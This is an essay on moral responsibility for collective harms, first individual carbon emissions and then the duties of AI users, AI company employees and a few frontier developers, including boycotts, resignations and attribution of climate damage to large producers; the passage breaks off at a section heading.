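Suppose Ella shares a car with her brother. If she doesn't go for a drive on Sunday, he will take the same drive and burn the same petrol, so her drive adds no harm, even in expectation. Anyone who thinks it is still wrong for her to drive needs a reason that does not depend on the difference she makes.

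In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, but who together cause agony. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. To avoid blaming bystanders, he limited the responsible group to the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

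Suppose that 1,000 drivers, including Ella, plan to take the same road, and that their fumes will make a village ill if at least 600 cars pass through. If Ella stayed at home, her brother would drive in her place, but nobody would replace any of the other drivers. No single driver can prevent the illness by staying at home, but any 401 drivers other than Ella could prevent it together, so each of them belongs to at least one smallest group. Ella belongs to none, because if she were one of the 401, her brother would drive and 600 cars would still pass. On this reading, Parfit's rule covers people whose restraint would change nothing because so many others are driving, but it excuses someone who would be replaced.

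Drivers do a lot of harm as a group. Galvin and Harris (2014) cite an estimate that transport in the United States emits more carbon than any entire country except the top three emitters, and that cars and trucks account for 60 per cent of this. But Sinnott-Armstrong denies that belonging to a harmful group makes a person's act wrong. He imagines an airport where everybody is talking so loudly that some travellers miss their flights. He sees nothing wrong with joining in if the others will go on talking anyway. He thinks a principle against joining harmful groups assumes what its supporters need to prove.

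The airport is a convenient example for him because missing a flight is a minor harm. Hardly anyone would say that the thousandth torturer may press his button because the other 999 will press theirs. However, the torturers want their victims to suffer, while the people at the airport only want to talk. Ella is more like the people at the airport, but she contributes to a much more serious harm.

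Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are responsible for taking part in a collective wrong, whether or not their own part changes the outcome. One example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no airman made a noticeable difference to the destruction, but Kutz holds each of them accountable because each intended to do his part. On this view, an airman is accountable even if somebody else would have taken his place.

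Kutz's account is therefore a better answer than Parfit's to the excuse that a substitute was available. It is harder to apply to Ella, because she has not joined a project to warm the planet. Hormio distinguishes members of organisations from people who belong only to a loose category, such as consumers. An employee or citizen can share in what an organisation does by intending to play a part in it. For consumers and polluters, Hormio relies on a weaker link, which she calls a "quasi-participatory intention". She adds that complicity sometimes calls only for regret, not blame, as it might for someone who discovers that the wood in her table came from a rainforest. If Ella is complicit, her complicity is probably mild.

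Fairness is another reason to emit less. The world can emit only so much carbon dioxide before warming passes any given level, and some people use far more of that amount than others. According to Bressler's figures, an average American emits 1,276 tonnes over a lifetime, compared with 347 tonnes for the average person worldwide and 127 for an average Indian. Much of the damage falls on people who emit little. Bressler estimated in 2025 that 83 per cent of the deaths from an extra tonne would be in low and lower-middle-income countries.

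Someone who takes more than her fair share can't defend herself by saying that her brother would otherwise have taken the extra. So if Ella has already used more than her share, fairness counts against her drive even though the drive changes nothing. But her share is hard to determine when no government has set one. During a drought, people who water their lawns despite a hosepipe ban clearly take advantage of neighbours who obey it. Without a ban, it is less clear that anyone has to stop watering.

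Sinnott-Armstrong similarly doubts that individuals must do their share of a job that belongs to the government. He thinks that if a government fails to repair an unsafe bridge, a citizen should press it to do so but has no obligation to fill in one crack, even if the bridge would be safe if everyone filled in one. The College of Charleston notes question whether this holds when filling a crack is easy, people will die if the bridge falls, and most others would help. This objection seems right, but it makes the duty depend on whether other people are likely to cooperate.

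### Changing what everyone does

If individual restraint achieves little without cooperation, perhaps people's first duty is to promote cooperation. Hormio reports several versions of this view. Baylor Johnson argues that people should seek an agreement to reduce emissions instead of treating unilateral cuts as their obligation. Henry Shue thinks greener shopping is not enough, and people need to build movements against the economic and political interests that block climate policy.

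Elizabeth Cripps developed the idea in *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013). She thinks an individual's main duty is to try to get governments and other organisations to act, and to help create effective organisations where none exist. She distinguishes this from "mimicking" duties, which require people to live as they would under a fair collective scheme, and from direct duties, such as helping the victims of climate change. She also says three overlapping groups should organise themselves: the young, those able to help, and polluters.

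Hormio objects that an unorganised group can't have obligations of its own. "The able" cannot make decisions as a group, so it makes little sense to say that the group has neglected a duty. But Cripps and Hormio both think that individuals have responsibilities to promote collective action, so the objection matters less than it might seem. Hormio says these responsibilities are greatest for people in key positions within powerful organisations. An energy minister, for example, has more responsibility than someone who can only vote.

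One letter to a politician is about as unlikely to change national policy as one drive is to cause a flood, so promotional duties face the same challenge as duties to emit less. The College of Charleston notes raise this against Sinnott-Armstrong, who rejects a duty to drive less but accepts a duty to work for political change. He needs to explain why making no difference excuses people from the first duty but not the second.

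He could say that political action has better odds. Suppose that 100,000 people campaign for a law that would prevent 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, and that they raise its chance of passing by 10 percentage points. In expectation they prevent a million tonnes, or an average of 10 tonnes each, which is more than two years of driving emits. But this calculation relies on averaging, as Kagan's does, and has the same weakness, because one extra campaigner might add much more or much less than the average. Anyone who accepts it for campaigning has little reason to dismiss it for driving.

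According to Insurance Journal's *Global Warming Could Kill 83 Million People by Turn of Next Century* (2021), Bressler, the economist behind the mortality figures, said that people should not take their own figures "too personally" and called for large-scale measures such as carbon pricing. This is sensible advice about what would help most, but his results still imply that personal emissions do harm.

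Private restraint and public action can also support each other. Hormio cites Marion Hourdequin, who argues that personal choices influence other people by communicating something to them. Someone who installs solar panels may persuade the neighbours that the panels work. Sinnott-Armstrong would not call a campaigner a hypocrite for driving, just as he would not criticise someone for accepting a tax break that she thought the government should abolish. Voters may be less forgiving, so a campaigner who flies every weekend could find it harder to persuade them.

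### Young's social connection model

Iris Marion Young thought that many serious injustices have no culprit. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy can't find anywhere affordable near her job, and she can't pay the deposit on the flat she finds further away. She and her children may become homeless, even though every landlord and agent she met obeyed the law and treated her decently.

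Young calls this a structural injustice. Many people follow accepted rules and pursue ordinary aims, and the combined result leaves some groups in danger of deprivation while others benefit. Under a liability model of responsibility, we look for whoever caused the harm and was at fault, as a court does after a crime. Young would keep this model, but she thinks it can't deal with harms that arise from normal behaviour. In her social connection model, by contrast, everyone who contributes to the unjust processes shares a forward-looking responsibility to change them, and they can meet it only by acting with others.

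Young developed the model mainly for housing and sweatshops, but climate ethicists have extended it to emissions. The model suits emissions because most people emit by using existing homes, roads and power stations. Under the model, Ella has a responsibility to help change a transport system that runs on petrol, whether or not she drives this Sunday, and she does not meet it by letting her brother have the car.

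Everyone can't do everything, so Young proposed four guides to what a particular person should do. Applied to climate change, they work roughly as follows:

- **Power:** People should concentrate on processes that they can influence. A bank director can change which power stations the bank finances, while a customer can only complain or move an account.
- **Privilege:** People who benefit from the present arrangements can usually bear more of the cost of changing them. A rich frequent flyer can give up some flights more easily than a nurse can give up the car that takes her to work.
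- **Interest:** People whom the injustice harms have a special interest in ending it. Farmers who face worsening droughts have good reason to organise, and they know things about the problem that officials may miss.
- **Collective ability:** Some people already belong to groups that can act together. Members of a trade union or a university can use its meetings, money and reputation instead of starting from nothing.

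The guides can conflict. Drought-stricken farmers have a strong interest in change but may have no money and little power. It seems harsh to give them responsibilities for a problem they did little to cause. Young replies that she is not blaming victims for the injustice, and that they are often best able to say what needs to change. This is a good reason to listen to them, but the heaviest demands should still fall on people with power and privilege.

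Martha Nussbaum raised a different objection in her foreword to the book. Young says that people should not feel guilty about contributing to structural injustice, but should take responsibility for changing it. Nussbaum replies that if someone had a responsibility to act last year and did nothing, she has failed to meet it, and it is odd to say that we may not blame her. If we could never blame people for this, they could put off their responsibilities indefinitely. Young's model would be more convincing if it allowed blame for people who knew about the problem, could have helped without unreasonable sacrifice, and made no effort.

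### Which duties do most theories support?

Sinnott-Armstrong, Cripps, Hormio and Young disagree about much else, but all think people should help bring about collective action on climate change. Someone can accept this duty without deciding whether a Sunday drive does harm. The duty is greater for people with more influence, because they can achieve more and have less reason to say their efforts are futile.

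The case for cutting one's own emissions is less secure. Expected harm and fairness both support it, especially for wealthy people who emit a lot for pleasure. Broome's reply to his critics is persuasive enough that these wealthy emitters should not assume their emissions are harmless. But reasonable people can disagree about how much each person has to give up, and people who cut their own emissions still need to act politically.

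The excuse that somebody else would do the same is strong only if the difference an act makes is all that matters. Ella's drive adds no expected harm, but only because her brother would burn all the petrol she saved by not driving. That does not make her share of emissions fair, and the excuse is a poor defence for someone who knowingly joins an organised project that does harm.

Blame is the hardest conclusion to establish for an ordinary emitter. Hormio says that no individual is responsible for climate change itself, although individuals can be responsible for increasing the risk of serious harm. The case for blame is much stronger against companies that spread misleading information about climate science to prevent regulation. Hormio thinks these companies have extra obligations to reduce emissions and compensate for the damage, because they made it harder for everyone else to understand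 the problem and act on it.

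## What do the users and employees of AI companies owe?

People who pay for a chatbot help fund the company behind it, and the company's employees help build what it sells. Hardly any of these people want a disaster, and most could say that someone else would carry on if they stopped. That excuse has some force for a motorist whose brother would otherwise take the car. Whether it has as much force for a subscriber or an engineer depends on what their money and work do.

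### Five principles from climate ethics

Persson and Hedlund, writing in the journal *AI and Ethics*, ask how much responsibility individuals have for guiding AI in a beneficial, safe and democratic direction. They mean forward-looking responsibility, and leave aside the question of whom to blame when a machine goes wrong. Climate ethicists have long argued over how to divide the work of cutting emissions and adapting to warming. Persson and Hedlund take five principles from that debate and apply each to AI:

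| Principle | Who should do more | What this implies for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Whoever can achieve the most | Large companies, powerful governments and international bodies do more than most individuals |
| Equality | Everyone equally, or whoever would make the results more equal | More kinds of people take part in decisions, so that AI's risks and benefits spread more evenly |
| Desert | Whoever created the problem | Companies, governments and people who work on AI do more, because they create more of the risk |
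| Need | Usually those who are less in need | People who are vulnerable to AI keep some responsibility, so that they also keep some influence |
| Ability | Whoever has the knowledge, money or power | Able people do more, and help others to become able |

In climate policy, desert usually means that those who caused the damage should repair it. Much of the harm that AI might do lies in the future, so Persson and Hedlund count the creation of risk instead of past harm. By this measure, an AI engineer has more responsibility than a teacher who has never worked on AI. Persson and Hedlund leave open whether the engineer must also take more care than the teacher over what she buys and how she votes.

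Climate ethicists often give poor countries lighter duties because cutting emissions is expensive. Persson and Hedlund doubt that lighter duties would help people in need in the case of AI. People with no responsibility for AI's direction may also have no say in it, and those whom AI could harm most have good reason to want a say.

This follows from Persson and Hedlund's claim that responsibility requires influence. Suppose a club's members make its board responsible for the finances but don't let it decide how to spend any money. The members have treated the board badly and acted irrationally. Persson and Hedlund conclude that anyone who gives a person responsibility must also give her the power to carry it out.

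That claim is convincing for a club, whose members assign both the task and the power to do it. Nobody assigns both to the users of AI. A philosopher can tell users that they share responsibility, but can't give them a vote on which models a company trains. The claim is more useful as a limit on responsibility, since it implies that users with little influence have little responsibility, except perhaps to organise and gain more influence.

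Ability matters whichever principle one uses to assign responsibility. If the aim is to get results, the people who can get them should do most of the work. The same is true if the aim is to spread AI's benefits more equally or to protect the vulnerable, because both aims also require ability. And people cannot have duties that they are unable to carry out. Persson and Hedlund add that ability can grow, so if a group ought to have more say over AI, others have a duty to help its members learn what they need to know. They also warn against relying too much on ability, because the most able companies and governments already have plenty of influence.

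### Is it wrong to use the product?

None of the five principles settles whether a user should stop using AI. In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, De Fine Licht (2025) comes closer by asking whether a university acts wrongly if it lets students use generative AI. He distinguishes two kinds of argument for a ban. The first, a difference-making argument, is that the university's own decision has bad effects, such as higher emissions. The second, a participation argument, is that the university should keep out of a harmful practice even if doing so changes nothing.

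He considers familiar harms. Data centres use a great deal of electricity and water. Workers in Kenya and Nigeria have had to read disturbing material to improve AI models, some for as little as $1.50 an hour. Students may give away private information without realising it.

De Fine Licht rejects the difference-making argument mainly because companies train general-purpose models for everybody, and would train them whatever one university did. A ban might also fail to reduce use, since students could keep using the models in secret. He considers the reply that a small contribution still does expected harm, but thinks one university's contribution to climate change is "effectively zero". He dismisses the reply too quickly, because a small share of a very large harm can matter, as the estimates for driving suggest. His point about training is better, because the electricity used to train a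 model does not rise with each new user.

He has several replies to the participation argument:

- The harms do not belong to AI as such, because companies could pay their workers properly and use cleaner power.
- A university can respond in ways that suit its purpose, for example by buying tools with good privacy protection and teaching students to use them well.
- Computers contain minerals from mines that exploit workers and damage the environment, so a university that refused every such involvement would have to give up computers.

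The last reply shows that a university can't avoid all involvement in harm, but not that it may ignore involvement it could easily avoid. A modern university can hardly function without computers, whereas universities managed without chatbots until recently. De Fine Licht's argument counts against a rule that always demands a ban, but universities may still have a weaker reason to cut back on chatbots.

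He also thinks universities could achieve more together. They are valuable customers and train the people AI companies want to hire, so he finds it plausible that they have a responsibility to press for better conditions. Most theories of individual climate duty support promotional duties like this one.

De Fine Licht does not discuss catastrophe, and only some of his reasoning applies to it. A customer who leaves is no more likely to stop a dangerous model than a harmless one. But companies could pay better wages and use cleaner electricity without changing the product, whereas a catastrophe might come from the capabilities that customers pay for. It is also harder to call a contribution "effectively zero" when the possible harm is everyone's death. On the other hand, the catastrophe may never happen, while investigators can document low wages and energy use.

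### A subscription in numbers

An invented example shows how much depends on unknown facts. Suppose a user pays 240 dollars a year to a company with yearly revenue of 70 billion dollars, roughly the revenue that press reports gave for OpenAI in September 2026, though the company had not confirmed it. Her payment is about 3.4 billionths of the company's revenue.

Suppose also that the whole revenue raises the chance of 8 billion deaths by one percentage point. That amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and the subscriber's proportional share is:

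80,000,000 × 3.4 billionths ≈ 0.27 expected deaths

On the 2021 estimate for driving, this would make a year's subscription about 260 times as harmful as a year behind the wheel. But if investors replaced every dollar that she withheld, her subscription would make no difference at all. Other assumptions give other answers:

| Effect of the whole revenue on the chance of 8 billion deaths | Share of her money that investors would replace | Expected deaths from one year's subscription |
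|---|---|---|
| Up 1 percentage point | None | 0.27 |
| Up 1 percentage point | 90 per cent | 0.027 |
| Up 0.01 percentage points | None | 0.0027 |
| Up 0.01 percentage points | 90 per cent | 0.00027 |
| Any effect | All | 0 |
| Down 1 percentage point | None | −0.27 |

In the last row, the company makes the world safer, perhaps by keeping a more reckless rival out of the lead, so the subscriber's payments would save lives.

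Nobody can yet say which row is closest to the truth. Experts have guessed at the risk from AI as a whole, but no one has worked out how much one company's income changes it. The example also assumes that every dollar does the same amount of harm, but some dollars pay for training new models and others for advertising. The assumption about investors could be wrong in either direction. Investors might cover a small loss without noticing, or they might watch subscriber numbers closely and put in less money when the numbers fall.

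The estimates for driving are uncertain too, but a subscription has no equivalent of the tonne of carbon dioxide from which they start.

The uncertainty does not automatically excuse the subscriber. If she gives the first row one chance in ten and otherwise expects no effect, her expected harm is 0.027 deaths, still about 26 times the figure for a year's driving. She can avoid that conclusion if she thinks the last row is about as likely as the first, so the result depends mostly on what she already believed about the company.

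Fairness gives a chatbot user less guidance than it gives a driver, because chatbot use has no limited budget like the one for carbon dioxide. Someone who asks a hundred questions a day leaves no fewer for anyone else.

### QuitGPT and the case for a boycott

One subscriber who cancels may achieve little, but a boycott tries to get many to cancel at once. The largest attempt so far began early in 2026, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given 12.5 million dollars to a fund supporting President Trump. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, a loose coalition of activists responded with QuitGPT, a campaign that asks people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Attack of the Fanboy describes one recruit, Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore who was already tired of the chatbot's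 rambling answers and decided to quit after learning of the donation.

The campaign grew after a dispute over military use. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access to Anthropic's Claude models in February and that Anthropic publicly refused. OpenAI made its own deal within hours of the breakdown, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, and demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters a few days later.

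It is hard to tell how many people have quit ChatGPT. TechRadar reported 17,000 pledges. Dagens later reported a figure of 700,000 in *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* but could not verify it. By 2 March the organisers claimed 1.5 million, but Farrant (2026) explained in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that they were counting people who had shared messages about the boycott as well as people who had cancelled. A newsletter, *Raving Against the Machine*, later put cancellations above four million without giving evidence. Even if four million people had each cancelled a subscription worth $240 a year, OpenAI would have lost $960 million a year, or about 1.4 per cent of a revenue of $70 billion.

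Supporters have reasons to think that even a modest loss could hurt OpenAI. Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, a historian's article in favour of the boycott, says that OpenAI was on track to lose $14 billion in 2026, which would leave it dependent on investors. Information for Practice's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026), which carries a passage from the same historian's argument, says that the great boycotts worked because they asked for something easy, such as buying a different coffee, and enough people did it. The timing may also help, since Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, found the campaign still active in June, when OpenAI was considering selling shares to the public and had more reason than usual to worry about its image.

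Some evidence suggests that users can change a company's decisions. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) records that when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested and the company brought it back. But OpenAI retired the model for good six months later, and keeping an old model running for a while is a much smaller concession than slowing down in a race.

The clearest effect of the 2026 dispute was probably to send people to a competitor. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store as OpenAI took the Pentagon contract, and QuitGPT recommends Claude and Google's Gemini as alternatives. Switching makes sense as a protest about donations or military contracts, but it does much less about structural risk, because the money still goes to a frontier developer. The boycott is easy to join because one chatbot can replace another, but this also lets the industry as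 a whole avoid its effects.

Switching companies could still reduce structural risk if it rewarded caution. Competition pushes companies to cut corners partly because customers pay for speed, and a company that gained users each time it accepted a limit would have a reason to accept more limits. Users would need to know which companies were really being careful, and keep choosing them even when a rival released a better product. The surge towards Claude shows that some users will switch over a public quarrel with the Pentagon, but few are likely to follow the details of a safety test.

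The AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026), in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, wants a broader boycott of all generative AI. He isn't very worried about extinction, but he fears catastrophes such as engineered diseases and attacks on power grids, and he doubts that the American government will prevent them. He calls a boycott a last resort and would end it once companies can make their systems reliable. He answers the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying that it is time to make a deal with China.

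A boycott of all generative AI would reduce the reward that companies are competing for. But it would need far more people than QuitGPT has persuaded, and many of those people use AI in office software that their employer chose. A user who thinks AI endangers everyone has a good reason to join if she expects others to do so. Otherwise, giving up AI mainly shows that she means what she says, as refusing to fly does for some climate campaigners. That can make her more persuasive, but someone who works on AI policy might learn more by using the systems.

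### Would somebody else do the job?

On Kutz's account of complicity, an employee of an AI company is accountable even if she is replaceable, because she has knowingly joined an organised project. His example of bomber crews is an imperfect comparison, since AI engineers do not mean to destroy anything. But an engineer who believes that her company's work carries a serious risk of catastrophe is knowingly helping to impose that risk. A user who pays for AI to check her spelling is much less involved.

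*Do you work at an AI lab?*, a post on a discussion forum, begs every employee of an AI company to resign. One reader disagreed, although he put the chance that AI will kill everyone at more than 50 per cent. He argued that a worried researcher's replacement would probably be almost as good at making AI more capable but would care far less about the danger. He concluded that she should stay, ready for when many employees try to persuade their bosses to pause.

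Replaceability is a weaker excuse for people with scarce skills. Ella's brother would burn the same petrol, but a new researcher may take months to find and may not be as good. If the replacement comes from a rival company, the rival slows down a little. When Carlsmith announced in 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, a reader estimated that the company offered mid-level engineers about $550,000 a year. If that is right, these engineers are not easy to replace, although such high pay also attracts many applicants.

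Suppose the invented company has 5,000 employees, and the 80 million expected deaths are divided equally among them instead of among its customers. Each employee's share is 16,000. If an employee resigned and her replacement did 95 per cent as much, her resignation would prevent 800 expected deaths. She would prevent as many by staying if her influence lowered the chance of catastrophe by one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Nobody could measure a change that small, so she cannot use the calculation to decide whether to leave. It does suggest that she should think harder about her choice than a subscriber needs to.

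### What kind of job is it?

80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, reviewed work at leading AI companies in 2023 and concluded that much depends on the role. It warned people against making the training of very large models more efficient unless they felt very good about the company. It was also wary of marketing and fundraising, which tend to speed up the industry. It viewed safety research more favourably, along with security work that prevents the theft of models.

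80,000 Hours thought that few junior employees at AI companies would change specific decisions, though a good one could become part of a company's conscience, and could complain, blow the whistle or resign if something went badly wrong. It advised people to save six to twelve months of living expenses so they could afford to leave. It also reported a warning from experts that employees may come to share their colleagues' views without ever hearing a good argument for them.

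A reader objected that asking whether to work for an AI company was like asking whether to work for a leading oil company, including in jobs unconnected with renewable energy. The reply was that releasing greenhouse gases is plainly harmful, whereas the effect of making AI more capable is unclear, and a careful AI company might greatly reduce the danger. This reply has some merit, because an AI company might discover a safety method that all its rivals could use, whereas selling oil can't cool the planet. That possibility helps to justify a job looking for such methods, but does much less to justify one that only makes the next model arrive sooner, which is more like drilling for oil.

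### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He concedes much to people who think he should have stayed away. He puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks Anthropic might be the company that does it. In his view, no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and the benefits do not justify the risk. The only viable defence he sees for taking that risk is that somebody else may build it anyway.

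He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. A leading company can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, publish its findings, set an example to its rivals and support regulation, and he expects these benefits to outweigh what Anthropic adds to the race. He also argues that a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall, so the company's record does not settle whether someone should work there.

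Other reasons are more personal. His background in philosophy suits the work, and he wanted to see firsthand what he had been writing about. He could also keep publishing his own views on AI, provided he made clear that he was not speaking for the company. He acknowledges an objection to the job itself, that the worst danger may come from systems that ignore even well-written instructions.

One critic asked why Carlsmith would accept shares in Anthropic when his work might show that a model was too dangerous to release. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He decided to take the shares for now, partly so that he could give money away and partly for his and his family's security. Another Anthropic employee said that the value of her shares hardly affected her judgement, and a reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The reader is right,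 and this is a reason for employees who judge whether models are safe to take their pay in cash.

Another reader asked when Anthropic should drop out of the race. Carlsmith had written that such a time might come, and that he wished he were more confident the company would recognise it and act. This matters for the case for staying, because influence is valuable only if an employee uses it, and it is easy to put off a confrontation for another year. Someone who decides in advance what would make her resign, and tells a friend outside the company, will find it harder to keep changing her conditions.

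### The case for leaving

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Pretraining is close to the kind of work that 80,000 Hours found hardest to defend. "I thought I can't be part of this anymore," he said, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. This is a participation reason, so it would hold even if Anthropic replaced him immediately.

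He also hoped to make a difference. In the posts announcing his departure, which NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reproduces, he asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that his announcement drew more than 125 million views and that he left before he was entitled to any shares. He had nothing to gain from talking up the company, which made him easier to believe. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat competitors, but he feared that the race would force it to.

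Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, but said that the risk from present models was low. Marcus then quoted Hubinger in his call for a boycott. Amodei published his own call for a slower pace later that month, though nothing shows that the resignation prompted it. Coxon probably did more to slow AI by resigning publicly than by withdrawing his skills, but most people who resign will not have such a large audience.

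Where employees go after leaving an AI company also matters. Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* points out that employees who left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic, which they thought would be more responsible. This added another competitor to the AI race. Someone who leaves for a university, a regulator or a campaign group does not add to the competition in this way.

Employees who want to stay could stop work together. A company can usually replace one researcher within a few months, but it would find it far harder to replace several hundred who stopped in the same week. *Do you work at an AI lab?* also suggests a strike to demand that companies drop work on capabilities in favour of safety. A reader thought that strikers would lose their jobs for now but might achieve something in a year or two, and worried that a union would put salaries ahead of survival. Since then, more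 than a thousand employees have signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI, though signing required much less of them than a strike would.

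## What changes when a few companies make most of the contribution?

An employee who leaves an AI company can often say that her part in its work was small. The company can't say this so easily, because only a few companies train the most capable models. How much this differs from climate change depends partly on whom we count, since most fossil fuel also comes from a fairly small number of producers.

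### Counting at the oil well or at the exhaust pipe

Carbon Majors is a database of about 180 of the world's largest producers of oil, gas, coal and cement. Its compilers assign each producer the emissions from its own operations and from burning the fuel it sells. According to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*, the latest update traces more than half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide in 2024 to 32 companies. It took 36 companies to reach half a year earlier and 38 five years ago.

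Governments own 16 of the 20 largest emitters. The top five (Saudi Aramco, Coal India, China's CHN Energy, the National Iranian Oil Company and Russia's Gazprom) accounted for 18 per cent of emissions in 2024. The five largest investor-owned companies, which include ExxonMobil and Shell, accounted for 5.5 per cent. Lawsuits against Western oil companies therefore concern a small share of current emissions.

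We could instead attribute the same emissions to consumers. We can count the carbon dioxide from Ella's Sunday drive as hers, her country's, or that of the company that pumped the oil. Each count may be accurate, but adding them would count the same gas three times.

There are good reasons to count emissions at the producer. A few dozen boards and ministries decide how much to spend on new wells and mines, and they know much more about the consequences than most drivers do. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, point out that fossil fuel companies have accurately predicted global warming since the 1970s and have used their money and power to cast doubt on it. But drivers benefit from the fuel and decide whether to burn it, and companies need that demand to keep selling oil.

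One party's responsibility for a harm does not reduce anyone else's. An oil company and a frequent flyer may both be to blame for the same tonne of carbon dioxide, the company for misleading the public about it and the flyer for emitting it needlessly. So climate change can have billions of contributors at the consumer end of the supply chain and a few dozen at the producer end. AI is similar, but with fewer companies at the producer end.

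### How few companies build frontier AI?

Because AI has no equivalent of the tonne of emissions, researchers count models and computing power. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024. American institutions produced 40 of the year's notable models, Chinese institutions 15 and European institutions three.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that companies owned 80 per cent of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers, up from 40 per cent in 2019. About three-quarters of the computing power was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. These shares are rough because Epoch's data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total.

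Many of the models in such counts are far from the frontier. Five American developers signed the White House accord in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Even with the leading Chinese developers included, there are probably no more than a dozen companies to consider.

Even fewer companies operate further up the supply chain. Nvidia, the sixth signatory, designs most of the chips that developers use to train leading models. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. If ASML stopped selling and servicing its machines, AI development would eventually slow down everywhere. ASML is therefore unusually able to help enforce an agreement, and so perhaps has a duty to do so, but this doesn't mean it is to blame for whatever its customers' customers build.

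Investors reduce the number of developers that make fully independent decisions. Google and Amazon have each put billions of dollars into Anthropic, although Google builds competing models. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI. Someone who holds a few shares through a pension fund has about as little influence over a developer as a subscriber does. But a company that provides both money and data centres can set conditions, and it should be held responsible if it chooses not to.

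Open-weight models make AI less concentrated. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run or change it. Once a company does this, control over what the model may do passes from the company to thousands of people, and the company can't take the model back. Those people are responsible for what they do with it, but only the company was responsible for deciding to publish.

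### Tracing heat damage to named companies

People who sue over an injury often have to show that it would not have happened but for the defendant's actions. Nobody can show this for one motorist, but Callahan and Mankin think scientists can now show it for large fossil fuel producers. Their method has three steps:

1. They use a climate model to simulate global temperatures with all emissions, and again without those of one company. The difference is the warming that the company caused. For Chevron, it was about 0.025°C in 2020.
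2. They estimate how this warming affected the five hottest days of each year in regions around the world.
3. They use past data on heat and economic growth to estimate how much income each region lost. Tropical regions lose more than one percentage point of growth for each extra degree on those five days, while the effect in temperate regions is modest.

The five largest emitters in the data caused these losses between 1991 and 2020:

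| Company | Estimated losses from extreme heat (trillion dollars) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | 2.05 | 0.85 to 3.64 |
| Gazprom | 2.00 | 0.83 to 3.55 |
| Chevron | 1.98 | 0.79 to 3.57 |
| ExxonMobil | 1.91 | 0.77 to 3.43 |
| BP | 1.45 | 0.59 to 2.60 |

The 111 producers in the study together caused about $28 trillion of losses, with a range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. The losses rise almost in proportion to emissions, at about $834 billion for each percentage point of the world's total emissions since 1850. For this kind of damage, at least, it makes sense to assign each company a share of the losses.

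The size of a company's share depends on when we start counting. A producer of 5 per cent of emissions caused $4.2 trillion of losses if we count from 1850, and $3.3 trillion if we count from 1977, the year of ExxonMobil's first reported successful projection of global warming. If we count from 1990, around the time scientists reached a consensus, the figure is $2.5 trillion. Choosing between these dates depends on whether a company should answer for harm it could not have foreseen, which we can't decide with a climate model.

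The estimates are also less certain for single events. Chevron's emissions probably cost the United States about $28.8 billion in the 2012 heatwave, but their effect on Russia's economy in the 2010 heatwave could have been anything from a $1 billion gain to a $7.7 billion loss. Callahan and Mankin also count only the harm from the companies' products. They acknowledge that fossil fuels have produced immense prosperity too, but argue that the companies have already been paid for it.

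In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) examined 226 heatwaves from 2000 to 2023 listed in a disaster database, and kept 213 after checking their statistical methods on each one. Climate change had made all 213 hotter and more likely. About half of the increase in intensity came from the emissions of 180 producers. The 14 largest producers contributed roughly as much to the heatwaves as the other 166 combined.

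Quilcaille and colleagues also found that 55 of the heatwaves would have been virtually impossible without climate change. The emissions of the former Soviet Union, the largest producer on their list, would have been enough by themselves to make 53 of these possible. Even the emissions of the smallest, the coal company Elgaugol, would have been enough for 16.

The 16 heatwaves might still have happened without Elgaugol. If an event has almost no chance of happening in a cooler climate, very slight warming can make it 10,000 times more likely and still leave it unlikely. The figures for different producers also overlap. If each of 180 producers made at least 16 heatwaves possible, the total would be at least 2,880, but there were only 213, so the figures can't be used as shares of the blame. Still, they make it harder for even a small coal company to be sure of what a motorist can say, that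 its emissions would never have been enough to matter by themselves.

### A farmer sues a power company

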